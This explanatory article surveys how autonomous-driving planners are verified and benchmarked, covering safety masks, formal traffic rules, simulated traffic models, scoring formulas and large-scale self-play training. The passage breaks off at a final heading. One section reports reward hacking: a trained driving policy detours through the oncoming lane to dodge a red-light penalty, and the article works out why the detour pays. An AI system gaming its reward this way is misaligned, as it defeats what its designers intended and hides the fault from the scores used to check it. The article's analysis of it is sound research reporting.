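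No planner can guarantee that the ego vehicle will never be in a collision, since even a parked car can be hit. Planning for everything that is physically possible would also make most roads undrivable. An oncoming car 2 m to the side could reach the ego vehicle's path in 0.7 seconds if it swerved at 8 m/s². A planner can therefore use a two-way road only if it assumes that oncoming drivers stay in their lane.

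Every such assumption trades safety for functionality. Pek points out that leaving a traffic rule out of the prediction doesn't invalidate the proof. The predicted area then also includes illegal movements, which only makes the car more cautious. If the Aachen planner instead assumed that drivers give way when they have to, it could pull out in front of the car waiting at the line, but the guarantee would no longer cover a driver who fails to give way.

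Lin and colleagues define legal safety more strictly, requiring that the ego vehicle cannot cause any traffic-rule violation, even one without a collision. The difference matters in their example of the car told to drive faster, where SanDRA selected slowing down in the current lane. Within the planning horizon, this was safe against every legal movement of the other vehicles. However, the car was already going too fast to restore the legal following distance without braking abruptly, and another rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason. No suggested action satisfied both rules, so the car carried out its fail-safe manoeuvre and braked to a standstill. Lin and colleagues' formal version of the braking rule accepts any fail-safe manoeuvre as a sufficient reason, but a court might not after a rear-end collision.

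### Do more traffic rules make the car less cautious?

A car that arrives in only a quarter of its attempts is of little use, however strong its safety guarantee. The unmasked planner isn't usable either, because at ten intersections a day, its collision rates would mean a crash every one to seven days. The low arrival rate counts against the method itself if a proof always requires this much caution.

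Krasowski and colleagues attribute the low goal-reaching rate mainly to conservative settings, which the proof requires under its current assumptions. They expect urban traffic rules to make the car less cautious at crowded intersections and mention preliminary experiments at Neuköllner Strasse that support this, but give no figures.

Traffic rules leave the ego vehicle more room when they limit the predicted behaviour of other drivers. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) shows this on a road with a no-passing sign. The usual approach computes everywhere another car could go, then removes the places where it would be breaking a rule. The remaining area can still include places the car could reach only by breaking a rule earlier. The paper's method writes the rules in temporal logic and applies them to the car's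 whole movement. The resulting area is smaller but still contains all legal behaviour, which makes it easier to find a safe trajectory. The example does not measure how often a car reaches its goal.

Formal rules for the ego vehicle remove some of the actions it can take. Without them, the version of SanDRA that allowed for every legal movement of other vehicles never crashed, but it complied with the rule against unnecessary abrupt braking in only 14 to 16 of 30 time steps, depending on the traffic. When Lin and colleagues added the rules, this rose to between 23 and 25 steps, but the car used fail-safe braking more and covered less distance. Even then, it complied with all three rules at once in only 20 to 21 of the 30 steps, partly because of the short gaps between vehicles at the start.

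### A test at sea

The most direct follow-up to the Aachen experiment concerns ships. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) wrote the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea in temporal logic and built a mask from them. When two vessels are on a collision course, the rules require a give-way vessel to change course and a stand-on vessel to keep its course and speed. The mask permits only manoeuvres that fulfil the ego vessel's current duty. If a collision becomes likely because the other vessel does not fulfil its duty, an emergency controller takes over.

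Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 dangerous encounters and used 30 per cent of them for testing. They trained three kinds of planner, each with ten random seeds: an unmasked baseline, a planner with an extra reward for following the rules, and a masked planner. They also tested the first two with the mask added only after training.

| Planner | Goal reached | Collisions | Rule violations per run | Time steps with emergency controller |
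|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Masked in training and testing | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.2% |
| Baseline, mask added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.1% |
| Rule reward, mask added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 10.0% |

Here the mask reduced functionality very little compared with the baseline, although the average run took 14 per cent longer. The extra reward for following the rules gave the highest goal-reaching rate but barely reduced collisions and violations.

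Adding the mask only after training roughly halved the goal-reaching rate. The researchers think the mask pushed these planners into situations they had rarely or never encountered in training. Wang found the reverse problem on motorways, where a policy trained with a safety layer drove badly without it.

On 49 real encounters from shipping data off the US coast, it mattered much less whether the mask was added during or after training. The planner trained with the mask reached its goal in 78.2 per cent of cases, the two given it after training in 78.3 and 82.4 per cent, and the unmasked baseline in 83.1 per cent. Krasowski and Althoff conclude that the real encounters were less critical than the generated ones.

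These results show that a planner can comply with formal rules and still reach its goal most of the time. They are weaker evidence that right-of-way rules would fix the problem in Aachen. The study did not include a masked planner without the rules, so it doesn't show how much the rules contributed. The task was also easier in some ways than driving through a junction, where a car usually has to wait for a gap. There was only one other vessel, which kept roughly the same course and speed, and there was plenty of open water to turn into.

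The guarantee also assumes that both vessels have engines, that there are no fixed obstacles, that the ego vessel moves exactly as its model predicts and measures the other vessel's state without error, and that no collision-avoidance rule applies at the start. The researchers proved compliance with the formal rules but not the absence of collisions, which they only observed in their tests.

The limit of two vessels comes from the rules. With three vessels, one encounter may require the ego vessel to hold its course while another requires it to turn, and the rules do not specify which duty takes precedence. Krasowski and Althoff argue that no formal check is possible until regulators settle this. Road traffic has a similar difficulty when four cars reach an intersection at once and each has to give way to the car on its right. Human drivers resolve this by waving one another through, which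 is hard to formalize.

### Better fail-safe planning

The other proposed remedy is to give the car more ways to escape, which allows the program to verify more actions. The Aachen planner could only brake fully or accelerate fully, while Pek's safety layer searches for a suitable fail-safe trajectory in each situation and can also steer around obstacles.

Pek reports that tests with recorded urban traffic showed no overly conservative behaviour. The Technical University of Munich article *Security software for autonomous vehicles* quotes Althoff as saying that the safety module caused no loss of driving performance in simulations close to everyday traffic. These statements seem to contradict the Aachen result, but the programs tested were different. Pek's layer protects planners that can already drive and have a wider range of fail-safe manoeuvres, while the Aachen policy had to learn to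 drive under a much cruder check.

Krasowski and colleagues knew of the more flexible method and planned to use it later. They chose the cruder one because training requires a very large number of checks, so each check has to be fast. Some of the lost functionality was therefore due to the need for scalability.

Wang and Althoff later used fuller fail-safe planning during training and concluded that it provided safety guarantees without making the learned planner perform worse. They tested it only on motorways, where no traffic crosses the ego vehicle's path. Each check also took longer than the 0.4 seconds between plans, which confirms the concern about speed.

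A planner could also become less cautious by considering only likely movements of other vehicles. Krasowski suggests combining such predictions with set-based ones, which cover every admissible movement and therefore tend to leave few actions available. The risk is that another vehicle makes a movement the prediction left out. SanDRA crashed when it used constant-speed predictions for other vehicles, even with the formal traffic rules added.

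## Traffic scenarios, simulated road users and scores

A planner's test results depend on the situations it starts in, how the simulated road users behave, and the formula used to score each run. Changing any of these can make the same planner look safer or more capable.

### What a scenario contains

A scenario describes one driving task in enough detail for someone else to rerun it. It specifies a map, the starting position and speed of every road user, the behavior of all road users except the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle's goal, and a time limit. CommonRoad, a benchmark framework for motion planning, stores all this in a standard file. According to *CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026), a CommonRoad benchmark also specifies the vehicle model, the constraints and the cost function, and a short identifier is enough to reconstruct it.

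Researchers can write scenarios by hand or convert them from recordings, and the two kinds test different things. *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic, 2025) uses both. Its hand-designed motorway scenarios are inspired by a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. In type A, the car ahead brakes. In type B, a car from the next lane cuts in and then brakes. In the "cutout" type, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals another car that is braking hard. The recorded scenarios come from highD. The table shows how often four of the paper's policies reached the goal.

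| Policy | Recorded | Type A | Type B | Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane and speed | 92.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Acts at random | 64.0% | 53.0% | 46.0% | 24.5% |
| Trained on recorded scenarios | 88.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 16.0% |
| Trained on all four kinds | 82.0% | 94.5% | 69.5% | 75.0% |

On the recorded scenarios, a car that never reacted to anything did better than every trained policy, though its lead over the policy trained on recordings was only two scenarios out of 50. Still, a high goal-reaching rate on ordinary motorway recordings is weak evidence of how well a planner handles danger. The hand-designed scenarios test this, because the car crashes unless it acts, but they don't show how often such situations occur on a real road.

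A third source is procedural generation, in which a program assembles scenarios from random choices. WiseMove, for example, placed up to six vehicles at random around its intersection. This method supplies as many scenarios as training requires, but it produces dangerous combinations only by chance. Human drivers are another source. In Bi and Wang's simulator, a person with a steering wheel and pedals drives near the planner's car, perhaps cutting in aggressively, and the program saves the encounter as a new scenario.

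### Searching for a scenario that makes the planner fail

An adversarial search deliberately looks for dangerous situations. It changes a scenario step by step, runs the planner after each change, and keeps the changes that bring the planner closest to failure.

Take a type B cut-in with both cars travelling at 20 m/s. Suppose that the planner under test reacts after half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², although its car could brake at 8 m/s². The search can change two numbers: the gap g at the moment of the cut-in and the other car's braking b. It measures each run by the distance left between the cars once both have stopped:

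distance left = g + 20²/(2b) − 20 · 0.5 − 20²/(2 · 4) = g + 200/b − 60

The search starts with a gap of 30 m and braking of 4 m/s², which leaves 20 m of room. Each round tests a gap 5 m smaller and, separately, braking 1 m/s² harder, and the search continues from whichever leaves less room.

| Round | With a smaller gap | With harder braking | Continues from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 m left | 10 m left | 30 m, 5 m/s² |
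| 2 | 5 m left | 3.3 m left | 30 m, 6 m/s² |
| 3 | Collision | Collision | – |

The search then has to check whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the collision. With a gap of 25 m and the vehicle ahead braking at 6 m/s², a planner that braked fully after the same half-second would stop with 23 m to spare, so the planner is at fault. An unrestricted search might go on to try a gap of 1 m and braking of 8 m/s². The ego vehicle would then need 35 m to stop and have only 26 m. Limits on the adversary's behaviour are needed to exclude such collisions, because the planner could not have avoided them and they are not evidence of a fault in it.

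Practical searches vary many more numbers and run a simulator instead of evaluating a formula. Another approach is to steer a learned traffic model towards the desired situations. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to do this, including hand-written cost functions, rewards and guidance from a language model.

A simpler search only selects from existing scenarios. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how nuPlan's Test14-hard set was built this way. The set's creators ran PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, on 100 recorded scenarios of each of 14 types and kept the 20 lowest-scoring scenarios of each type, 280 in total.

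This selection makes comparisons with PDM-Closed somewhat unfair, because the scenarios are the ones on which it performed worst. In Hagedorn and colleagues' tests, PDM-Closed and CaRL, a planner trained with reinforcement learning, both scored 93 out of 100 on Val14, a general set of nuPlan scenarios. On Test14-hard, CaRL scored 85 and PDM-Closed scored 76, but part of that gap may come from how the scenarios were chosen.

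### Replayed road users

Replayed road users move realistically but pay no attention to the ego vehicle, which can make a cautious planner look dangerous.

Suppose a recorded driver stopped at a stop line, waited one second and drove on, and a pedestrian then walked across the spot where the car had been. In the simulation, a more cautious planner waits three seconds, and the replayed pedestrian walks into the side of the stationary car. The planner could have avoided the collision only by leaving when the recorded driver did, but it has no information about when that was.

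Such collisions occur in benchmarks. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) found replayed pedestrians who walked into a stopped ego vehicle and scenarios that began with another road user already inside the ego vehicle's outline. Karnchanachari and colleagues kept pedestrians and cyclists on their recorded paths even in nuPlan's reactive mode because these road users often behave uncooperatively and are therefore hard to model.

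### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which controls nuPlan's reactive cars, sets a vehicle's acceleration to

dv/dt = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

where v is the current speed, v₀ the desired speed, a the maximum acceleration and s the gap to the vehicle ahead. The exponent δ is usually 4. The desired gap s\* is

s\* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv/(2√(ab))

where s₀ is the gap at a standstill, T the desired time gap, Δv the speed at which the vehicle is closing in, and b a comfortable braking rate.

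For example, an IDM car might be driving at 10 m/s with a desired speed of 15 m/s, a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s² and a desired gap of 17 m. If the vehicle ahead is 34 m away and travelling at the same speed, the IDM car accelerates at 0.8 m/s². If the ego vehicle cuts in at the same speed and leaves a gap of 8.5 m, the IDM car immediately brakes at 4.8 m/s².

This politeness can hide a fault in the planner. The ego vehicle may take a gap that is much too small, but the run ends without a collision because the other car makes room. A human driver might be looking elsewhere or refuse to give way. A planner trained in such traffic can also learn to rely on other cars making room.

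Hagedorn and colleagues tested this by replacing IDM with SMART, a traffic model trained on recorded driving. CaRL had been trained with IDM traffic, and its score for lane changes in very dense traffic fell from 66 to 29 with SMART. However, its score at medium density rose from 38 to 49, and there were only ten scenarios at each density.

IDM can also make a planner look worse than it is. An IDM car doesn't detect vehicles in neighbouring lanes, so it doesn't react to the ego vehicle's lane change until the ego vehicle is in front of it. Peng and colleagues show an IDM car at a junction following the centre of its lane straight into the ego vehicle's path, whereas their learned road user steers around the ego vehicle.

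Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that IDM traffic may also give an unfair advantage to planners that use IDM, because both make similar assumptions about how vehicles behave.

### Learned road users

Learned traffic models imitate recorded drivers but still respond to the ego vehicle. SMART works much like a language model, predicting every half-second which of 1,024 short movements each vehicle will make next. Over eight seconds, its vehicles ended up on average 0.75 m from the recorded paths, compared with 9.6 m for IDM vehicles. In Hagedorn and colleagues' tests, SMART always picked the most likely movement, so the traffic was realistic on average but contained few surprises.

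Peng and colleagues built a different learned model for nuPlan, which uses diffusion to gradually turn random noise into plausible trajectories. To save computing time, the model controls only the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle, while the others follow their recorded trajectories.

Both groups tested some of the same planners on Test14-hard. PDM-Closed follows written rules, and PlanTF and Diffusion Planner learned by imitating human drivers. The first row gives the score of the recorded human trajectory, executed as if a planner had produced it.

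| | IDM (Hagedorn) | SMART (Hagedorn) | IDM (Peng) | Diffusion traffic (Peng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 69 | 64 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 60.3 | 73.4 |

The two studies' results agree to within about a point when IDM controls the traffic, but they rank the two planners in opposite order when the traffic is learned. PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in SMART traffic and loses to it by 8 in diffusion traffic, although the scenarios and the scoring formula are the same.

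One likely reason is that Peng and colleagues' traffic stays closer to the recordings, since many of its vehicles replay them. This helps the recorded human trajectory, which cannot adapt when other vehicles deviate from the recording, and probably also helps planners that imitate human drivers. Diffusion Planner may benefit further because it uses the same type of network as the surrounding traffic, much as an IDM planner may benefit from IDM traffic.

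Hagedorn and colleagues' results on Val14 give little support to their conclusion that IDM traffic distorts planner rankings. Nearly all scores fell when they switched from IDM to SMART, typically by two to five points, but apart from ties, only two low-scoring planners out of 13 swapped places. The choice between two learned models affected the ranking more than the choice between IDM and SMART.

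### Four benchmarks

CARLA, nuPlan, Waymax and CommonRoad differ in all of these respects:

| Benchmark | Length of an episode | Other road users | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard | Several minutes, on routes of up to 10 km | Rule-based vehicles that can change lanes, plus staged events such as a pedestrian darting into the road | Share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction |
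| nuPlan | 15 seconds | Replayed, or IDM vehicles that follow the centre of their lane | Pass-or-fail checks multiplied by a weighted average |
| Waymax | 8 seconds | Replayed, or IDM vehicles that follow the recorded drivers' paths | Separate figures for collisions, leaving the road, progress and others |
| CommonRoad | Set by each scenario | Usually predefined trajectories | Cost function set by each benchmark |

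Waymax, a simulator for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised one by multiplying progress by a success rate. CommonRoad leaves even more of the evaluation to the researcher. For example, Abdelhamid and colleagues ended each episode when the car reached its goal, collided, left the road, stood still or ran out of time, and reported how often each happened.

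CARLA and nuPlan each have a fixed formula. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score for a route is

score = R / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

where R is the percentage of the route completed, n the number of infractions of each type, and c the weight of that type. The weights are 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Driving too slowly for the surrounding traffic also counts as an infraction.

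nuPlan's score for a scenario is

score = 100 · M · (5·TTC + 5·progress + 4·speed limit + 2·comfort)/16

where TTC measures whether the car kept enough time to collision. Each term in the brackets lies between 0 and 1. The multiplier M is the product of four checks: no collision that was the ego vehicle's fault, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, and making at least some progress. Failing a check reduces the whole score to zero or, for some lesser failures, halves it.

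### How the formula decides who wins

A scoring formula reflects judgements about how much worse one kind of driving is than another. On an otherwise perfect CARLA route, one collision with a vehicle lowers the score from 100 to 59, and running one red light lowers it to 71. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the two penalties as nearly the same. nuPlan's formula has no term for red lights.

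Suppose a traffic light turns red as the ego vehicle approaches. Planner A brakes hard and stops at the line, while Planner B drives through without hitting anyone. Both otherwise drive perfectly.

| | CARLA | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Planner A (brakes hard and stops) | 100 | 87.5 |
| Planner B (runs the red light) | 71 | 100 |

In nuPlan, planner A fails the comfort check and loses 2 of the 16 points in the average, while planner B loses none despite running a red light. CARLA has no comfort term but penalizes running the red light. A comparison based only on nuPlan's score would therefore favor B.

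Some formulas can also give a planner a higher score for stopping early than for finishing the route. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied the score by a factor, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A planner that hit one vehicle in every tenth of the route would score 20 × 0.6² = 7.2 if it stopped for good after a fifth of the route, but only 100 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6 if it drove to the end. Participants tuned their planners to stop at the point that gave the highest score, so CARLA changed the formula in March 2025. Under the new formula, the same planner scores 8.3 for stopping early and 12.5 for finishing.

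The new formula removes the incentive to stop but reduces the penalty for repeated collisions. In this example, the tenth collision now lowers the planner's score of 13.7 by 1.2 points. The formula therefore favours functionality over safety for a planner that cannot yet finish a route safely.

Averaging scores involves another implicit choice about whether one very bad drive should outweigh several slightly imperfect ones. Peng and colleagues also report a success rate, the share of scenarios with a score above zero, and a pass rate, the share in which every core part of the score, such as safety, comfort and efficiency, is above one half. On Test14-hard with their learned traffic, PDM-Closed had a slightly higher success rate than PlanTF (80.9 against 79.4 per cent) but a much lower pass rate (46.7 against 67.3 per cent). PDM-Closed avoided complete failure about as often as PlanTF but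 more often did badly on at least one aspect of driving.

### The best results so far

Hagedorn and colleagues tested several planners on nuPlan, and CaRL had the best results when the learned model SMART simulated the traffic. It scored 90 on Val14 and 82 on Test14-hard, compared with 89 and 74 for PDM-Closed. They attribute this to CaRL's closed-loop training, whereas the imitation-trained planners learned only from recordings. Only one of the tested planners was trained with reinforcement learning, so other features of CaRL could also explain the difference.

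A one-point lead on Val14 means little, because the same planner's score can differ by more than that between papers. *CaRL* (2025), which introduced the planner, reports 90.6 for it with IDM traffic and more than 92 for PDM-Closed, whereas Hagedorn and colleagues measured 93 for both.

Scores in CARLA vary widely with route length. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a highest score of 6.8 out of 100 on Leaderboard 2.0. Scores are much higher on Bench2Drive, which consists of 220 short routes in the same simulator. The best in Wang and colleagues' collection of published results is 89.15, from the planner SparseDriveV2, which completed 70 per cent of the routes without an infraction.

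Much of this gap comes from multiplying penalties together. A planner that keeps 89 per cent of its points on one short route would keep only about 10 per cent over twenty such routes in a row. Scores on the short routes also depend on the scoring rules. The planner Hydra-NeXt's score rises from 65.9 to 73.9 when Bench2Drive allows more time and reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it.

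### Do scores predict driving elsewhere?

Wang and colleagues found that a newer open-loop score largely predicted the closed-loop ranking. When they tested the score's parts separately, progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive score, while avoiding collisions had one of only 0.45.

The eight planners' collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, which is too narrow a range to predict much, whereas their progress scores ranged from 78.7 to 91.3. The result therefore doesn't show that avoiding collisions is unimportant. With only eight planners, both correlations are also very uncertain. If developers optimised for progress because of this result, the correlation might well disappear.

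A more direct test is to run one planner on many benchmarks without adjusting it. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) does this with a policy that drives from a front camera. The developers trained it on about 1,800 hours of public driving data and used the same network weights on six benchmarks. They report that it performed about as well as the best published policy on each, counting only policies that learned by imitation, without closed-loop training or tuning for a particular benchmark. This result suggests that a planner can do well under several scoring rules at once, but a high score on one benchmark may still come from tuning to that benchmark's traffic and scoring formula.

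## Scaling up: self-play in fast simulators

Replayed recordings, the Intelligent Driver Model and learned traffic models each distort a planner's results differently. Self-play replaces all three with the policy being trained, which controls the other road users as well as the ego vehicle. The traffic reacts to the ego vehicle and improves along with it, and every simulated vehicle adds to the policy's experience.

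Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used Gigaflow, a simulator and training system from Apple, to apply self-play on a much larger scale than in earlier driving research. They trained a planner over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, without any recordings of human drivers.

### A world of moving rectangles

Gigaflow represents each road user as a rectangle with a position, a heading and a speed. It produces no images and detects collisions without simulating the impact. Each simulated step therefore takes so little computation that eight GPUs (graphics processors) can run 38,400 separate worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A step covers 0.3 seconds of driving, and the system simulates and learns from 4.4 billion steps an hour.

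A full training run takes just under ten days and covers a trillion steps, or about 9,500 years of driving. At the developers' estimate of less than $5 per million km, the run costs under $8,000. Paxton and colleagues trained each of their policies on about 28 hours of driving, about one three-millionth as much.

The roads vary less than the distance driven suggests. Training uses eight synthetic maps from CARLA with 136 km of lanes in total, which the program stretches, shears and mirrors into 128 versions. Most of the variety comes from the traffic. Road users start at random places and head for random goals, and traffic lights have random timings. A fifth of episodes have no working lights.

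### One network, many kinds of driver

At each step, a road user observes its own state, the nearby road, and the positions, sizes and speeds of up to 20 other road users, but not their goals. It then picks one of 12 actions, each of which changes its forward and sideways acceleration by set amounts. The same neural network chooses the actions for cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. The network has six million parameters, half of which belong to the critic, which is needed only during training.

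If every road user had the same reward, the policy would learn to drive only among vehicles with its own priorities. Gigaflow therefore draws new reward weights for each road user in each episode. Reaching a goal earns 1 point, and a collision at v metres per second costs

α + 0.1v

where α is a random number between 0 and 3. A crash at 10 m/s costs the most reckless driver 1 point and the most cautious driver 4. The weights for running red lights, harsh acceleration and leaving the road vary in the same way. Some of the resulting drivers are careful, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

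The network receives the weights of the road user it controls but not those of the others, so it has to allow for a neighbour that may not stop. After training, the developers can make the planner cautious by setting its weights, without retraining it.

Gigaflow also degrades some drivers. Up to 5 per cent occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent sometimes brake sharply for no reason. The system leaves their experience out of the training data, so the policy learns to cope with such drivers without imitating them.

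Discounting discourages waiting, because a goal is worth less the later the car reaches it. The developers limited red lights to ten seconds in training so that a driver with a high red-light penalty would never gain by running one. They report that the policy also waits at the longer red lights in the benchmarks.

### Discarding uneventful driving

Gigaflow trains with PPO, which updates the policy according to each action's advantage, the difference between the return that followed the action and the return the critic predicted. On a straight, empty road the critic's prediction is nearly perfect, so the advantage is close to zero and the policy learns almost nothing.

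The system discards every step whose advantage is smaller in magnitude than 1 per cent of a running average of the largest advantages. If that average is 5, the threshold is 0.05. If the critic predicted a return of 2.00 and the estimate afterwards is 2.01, the advantage is only 0.01 and the system discards the step. If a car cuts in and the estimate falls to 0.50, the advantage is −1.50 and the system keeps the step.

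This filter removes about 80 per cent of the data on average and raises training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps a second. In shorter experiments it also produced better policies. Policies trained without it failed to reach up to 5 per cent of their goals in time.

Filtering eases the problem of rare accidents that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described by stopping uneventful driving from taking up most of the computation, though it doesn't make accidents more frequent. They estimated that keeping accidents to one in a billion episodes takes at least about a billion training episodes. Gigaflow's episodes last at most 1,200 steps, so a trillion steps amount to more than 800 million episodes. Fast simulation therefore comes close to the minimum that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought impractical, but only for the kinds of accidents that occur in the simulator.

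### How the policy performed

Some skills took much more experience to learn than others. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. Vehicles from every lane merged reliably only after 100 billion steps.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the finished policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without further adaptation, and it beat the best earlier results they knew of on all three. Its lead on nuPlan's Val14 scenarios was small, at 93.8 points to 92.2. Its training maps also came from CARLA, so that benchmark was not entirely new to it.

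In a separate test of endurance, the policy drove more than 3 million km on average between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. This took 17.5 years of simulated driving per incident. The test was considerably easier than training:

- Every driver had cautious reward weights.
- There were 50 road users in each world instead of up to 150.
- The vehicles responded to commands without random noise.
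- The policy made 15 decisions a second instead of about three.
- Each vehicle appeared 10 cm larger on every side, which added a safety margin.

For comparison, the developers cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. These figures differ by a factor of 33, so the comparison depends heavily on the setting and on what counts as a crash. The self-play policy also shares the road only with careful copies of itself, unlike human drivers.

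### Who caused the benchmark collisions

The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each one and judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. The table gives their explanations, with the Waymax percentages converted to counts.

| Cause, according to the developers | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|
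| Invalid starting position or sensor noise | 9 | 78 |
| Replayed pedestrian walked into the ego vehicle | 4 | – |
| Another road user violated a traffic light | 2 | – |
| Unavoidable behaviour of an IDM vehicle | – | 104 |
| Avoidable and the policy's fault | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 187 |

The policy's developers made this attribution themselves, but they published videos of the collisions so that others can check it. In Waymax, replaying the human drivers' own trajectories produced collisions in 0.61 per cent of scenarios, compared with 0.43 per cent for the policy, so many of the collisions probably do come from the benchmark.

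nuPlan's automatic check was less lenient. It is meant to count only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault, and it gave the policy 98.4 out of 100. The missing 1.6 points correspond to at least 18 of the 1,118 scenarios, whereas the developers blamed none of the 15 collisions on the policy. An automatic check can easily misjudge a car that starts inside another one. The two collisions involving traffic-light violations are more debatable, because an attentive driver can sometimes avoid a car that runs a red light, and the policy had met many such cars in training.

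### The attempt in Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to use a self-play planner to drive a real car in their city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), they followed Gigaflow's approach using PufferDrive, a public simulator and training program that also represents traffic as simple objects. They added traffic lights, pedestrians and a limit on tyre grip, and trained the planner on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes.

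They trained two networks for eight to ten days each on a single GPU. One, called Deep Sets, summarises each group of observed objects before it decides. The other is a Transformer, which can relate every object to every other. This is more a test of the approach than an exact replication, because the researchers did not aim to match Gigaflow's benchmark scores. The table shows the driving scores on three sets of CARLA routes, with the share of the route completed in brackets.

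| CARLA routes | Gigaflow | Deep Sets | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 (97%) | 30 (56%) | 29 (84%) |
| LAV | 99 (99%) | 27 (52%) | 17 (80%) |
| Longest6 | 92 (99%) | 18 (36%) | 23 (67%) |

The Transformer scored low mostly because it left the route, got stuck and broke traffic rules. Collisions with other road users contributed little. Across all three sets, it hit or was hit by 15 vehicles and one pedestrian, which Sisask and colleagues consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's record.

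The policies left the planned route in 45 per cent of scenarios. In one case, stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint, so the car began its turn and then went back to the main road. In another 17 per cent of scenarios, the car got stuck. Sometimes it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car. Both braked in time, but then neither moved out of the way.

Stop-sign violations were also common. The map did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, so the researchers treated them all as give-way signs and did not penalise driving on. They watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62 per cent, the car had no other vehicle to take into account. In 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

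### Cheating at the traffic lights

The researchers also reviewed 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. About 84 per cent arose because training and CARLA defined a violation differently. In training, the car received a penalty only if it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the intersection when the light changes.

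In the other 16 per cent, the car drove around the stop line. The line covered only the lane that enters the intersection, so the car moved into the oncoming lane, passed the light there and avoided the penalty. This is reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

A rough calculation from the published reward weights shows why the detour can be better for the agent than waiting. Each waypoint is worth 0.25 points, and waypoints are about five seconds apart, so waiting ten seconds at a light delays about 0.5 points of reward. The penalty for driving against the lane direction is at most 0.025 points per step, or 0.25 points a second. A detour of less than two seconds through the oncoming lane therefore loses fewer points than the wait delays. Crossing the line on red carries a penalty of up to 1 point, which does deter that violation.

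WiseMove could have the same problem. Its monitor checks logical rules only as written, so a car that avoids the stop region would satisfy the rule about stopping there. More training does not remove such a loophole and may make the policy better at finding it. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through the intersection on red, which would apply in any lane.

### Giving way to copies of oneself

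The researchers built test scenarios on the Tartu map to see which traffic rules had emerged without a reward. The Transformer turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 cases, although it often changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns.

The policy did not learn who has priority. In 63 scenarios, a car on a main road and a car at a stop line on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed only one outcome.

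Two copies of the same policy can settle who goes first in any way that works for both, but human drivers expect the car on the side road to wait for the car on the main road. The lack of collisions in this test therefore provides little evidence about mixed traffic. In CARLA, two of the Transformer's 15 vehicle collisions happened because it did not give way at a four-way stop.

Its behaviour towards pedestrians was just as irregular. It stopped for 39 per cent of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14 per cent of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and drove across in front of them in the other 15 per cent.

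### Hidden differences in steering and acceleration

The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers varied how the training vehicles responded to commands. For each vehicle, they drew a steering gain and an acceleration gain at random between 0.9 and 1.1, and multiplied every steering or acceleration command by the matching gain. With a steering gain of 0.9, a command of 10 degrees turns the wheels by 9 degrees.

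Because the policy does not observe these gains, it cannot calculate the exact command in advance and has to correct its course based on how the car responds. A policy trained with perfectly predictable steering never has to do this. In CARLA, where commands act through more complicated dynamics, the earlier policies steered too much or too little.

Gigaflow also varies how vehicles respond, but it includes the parameters for this response in the policy's observations. It still did well in CARLA, perhaps because its training added random noise to the vehicles' motion, which also forces the policy to correct itself.

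### What could account for the gap

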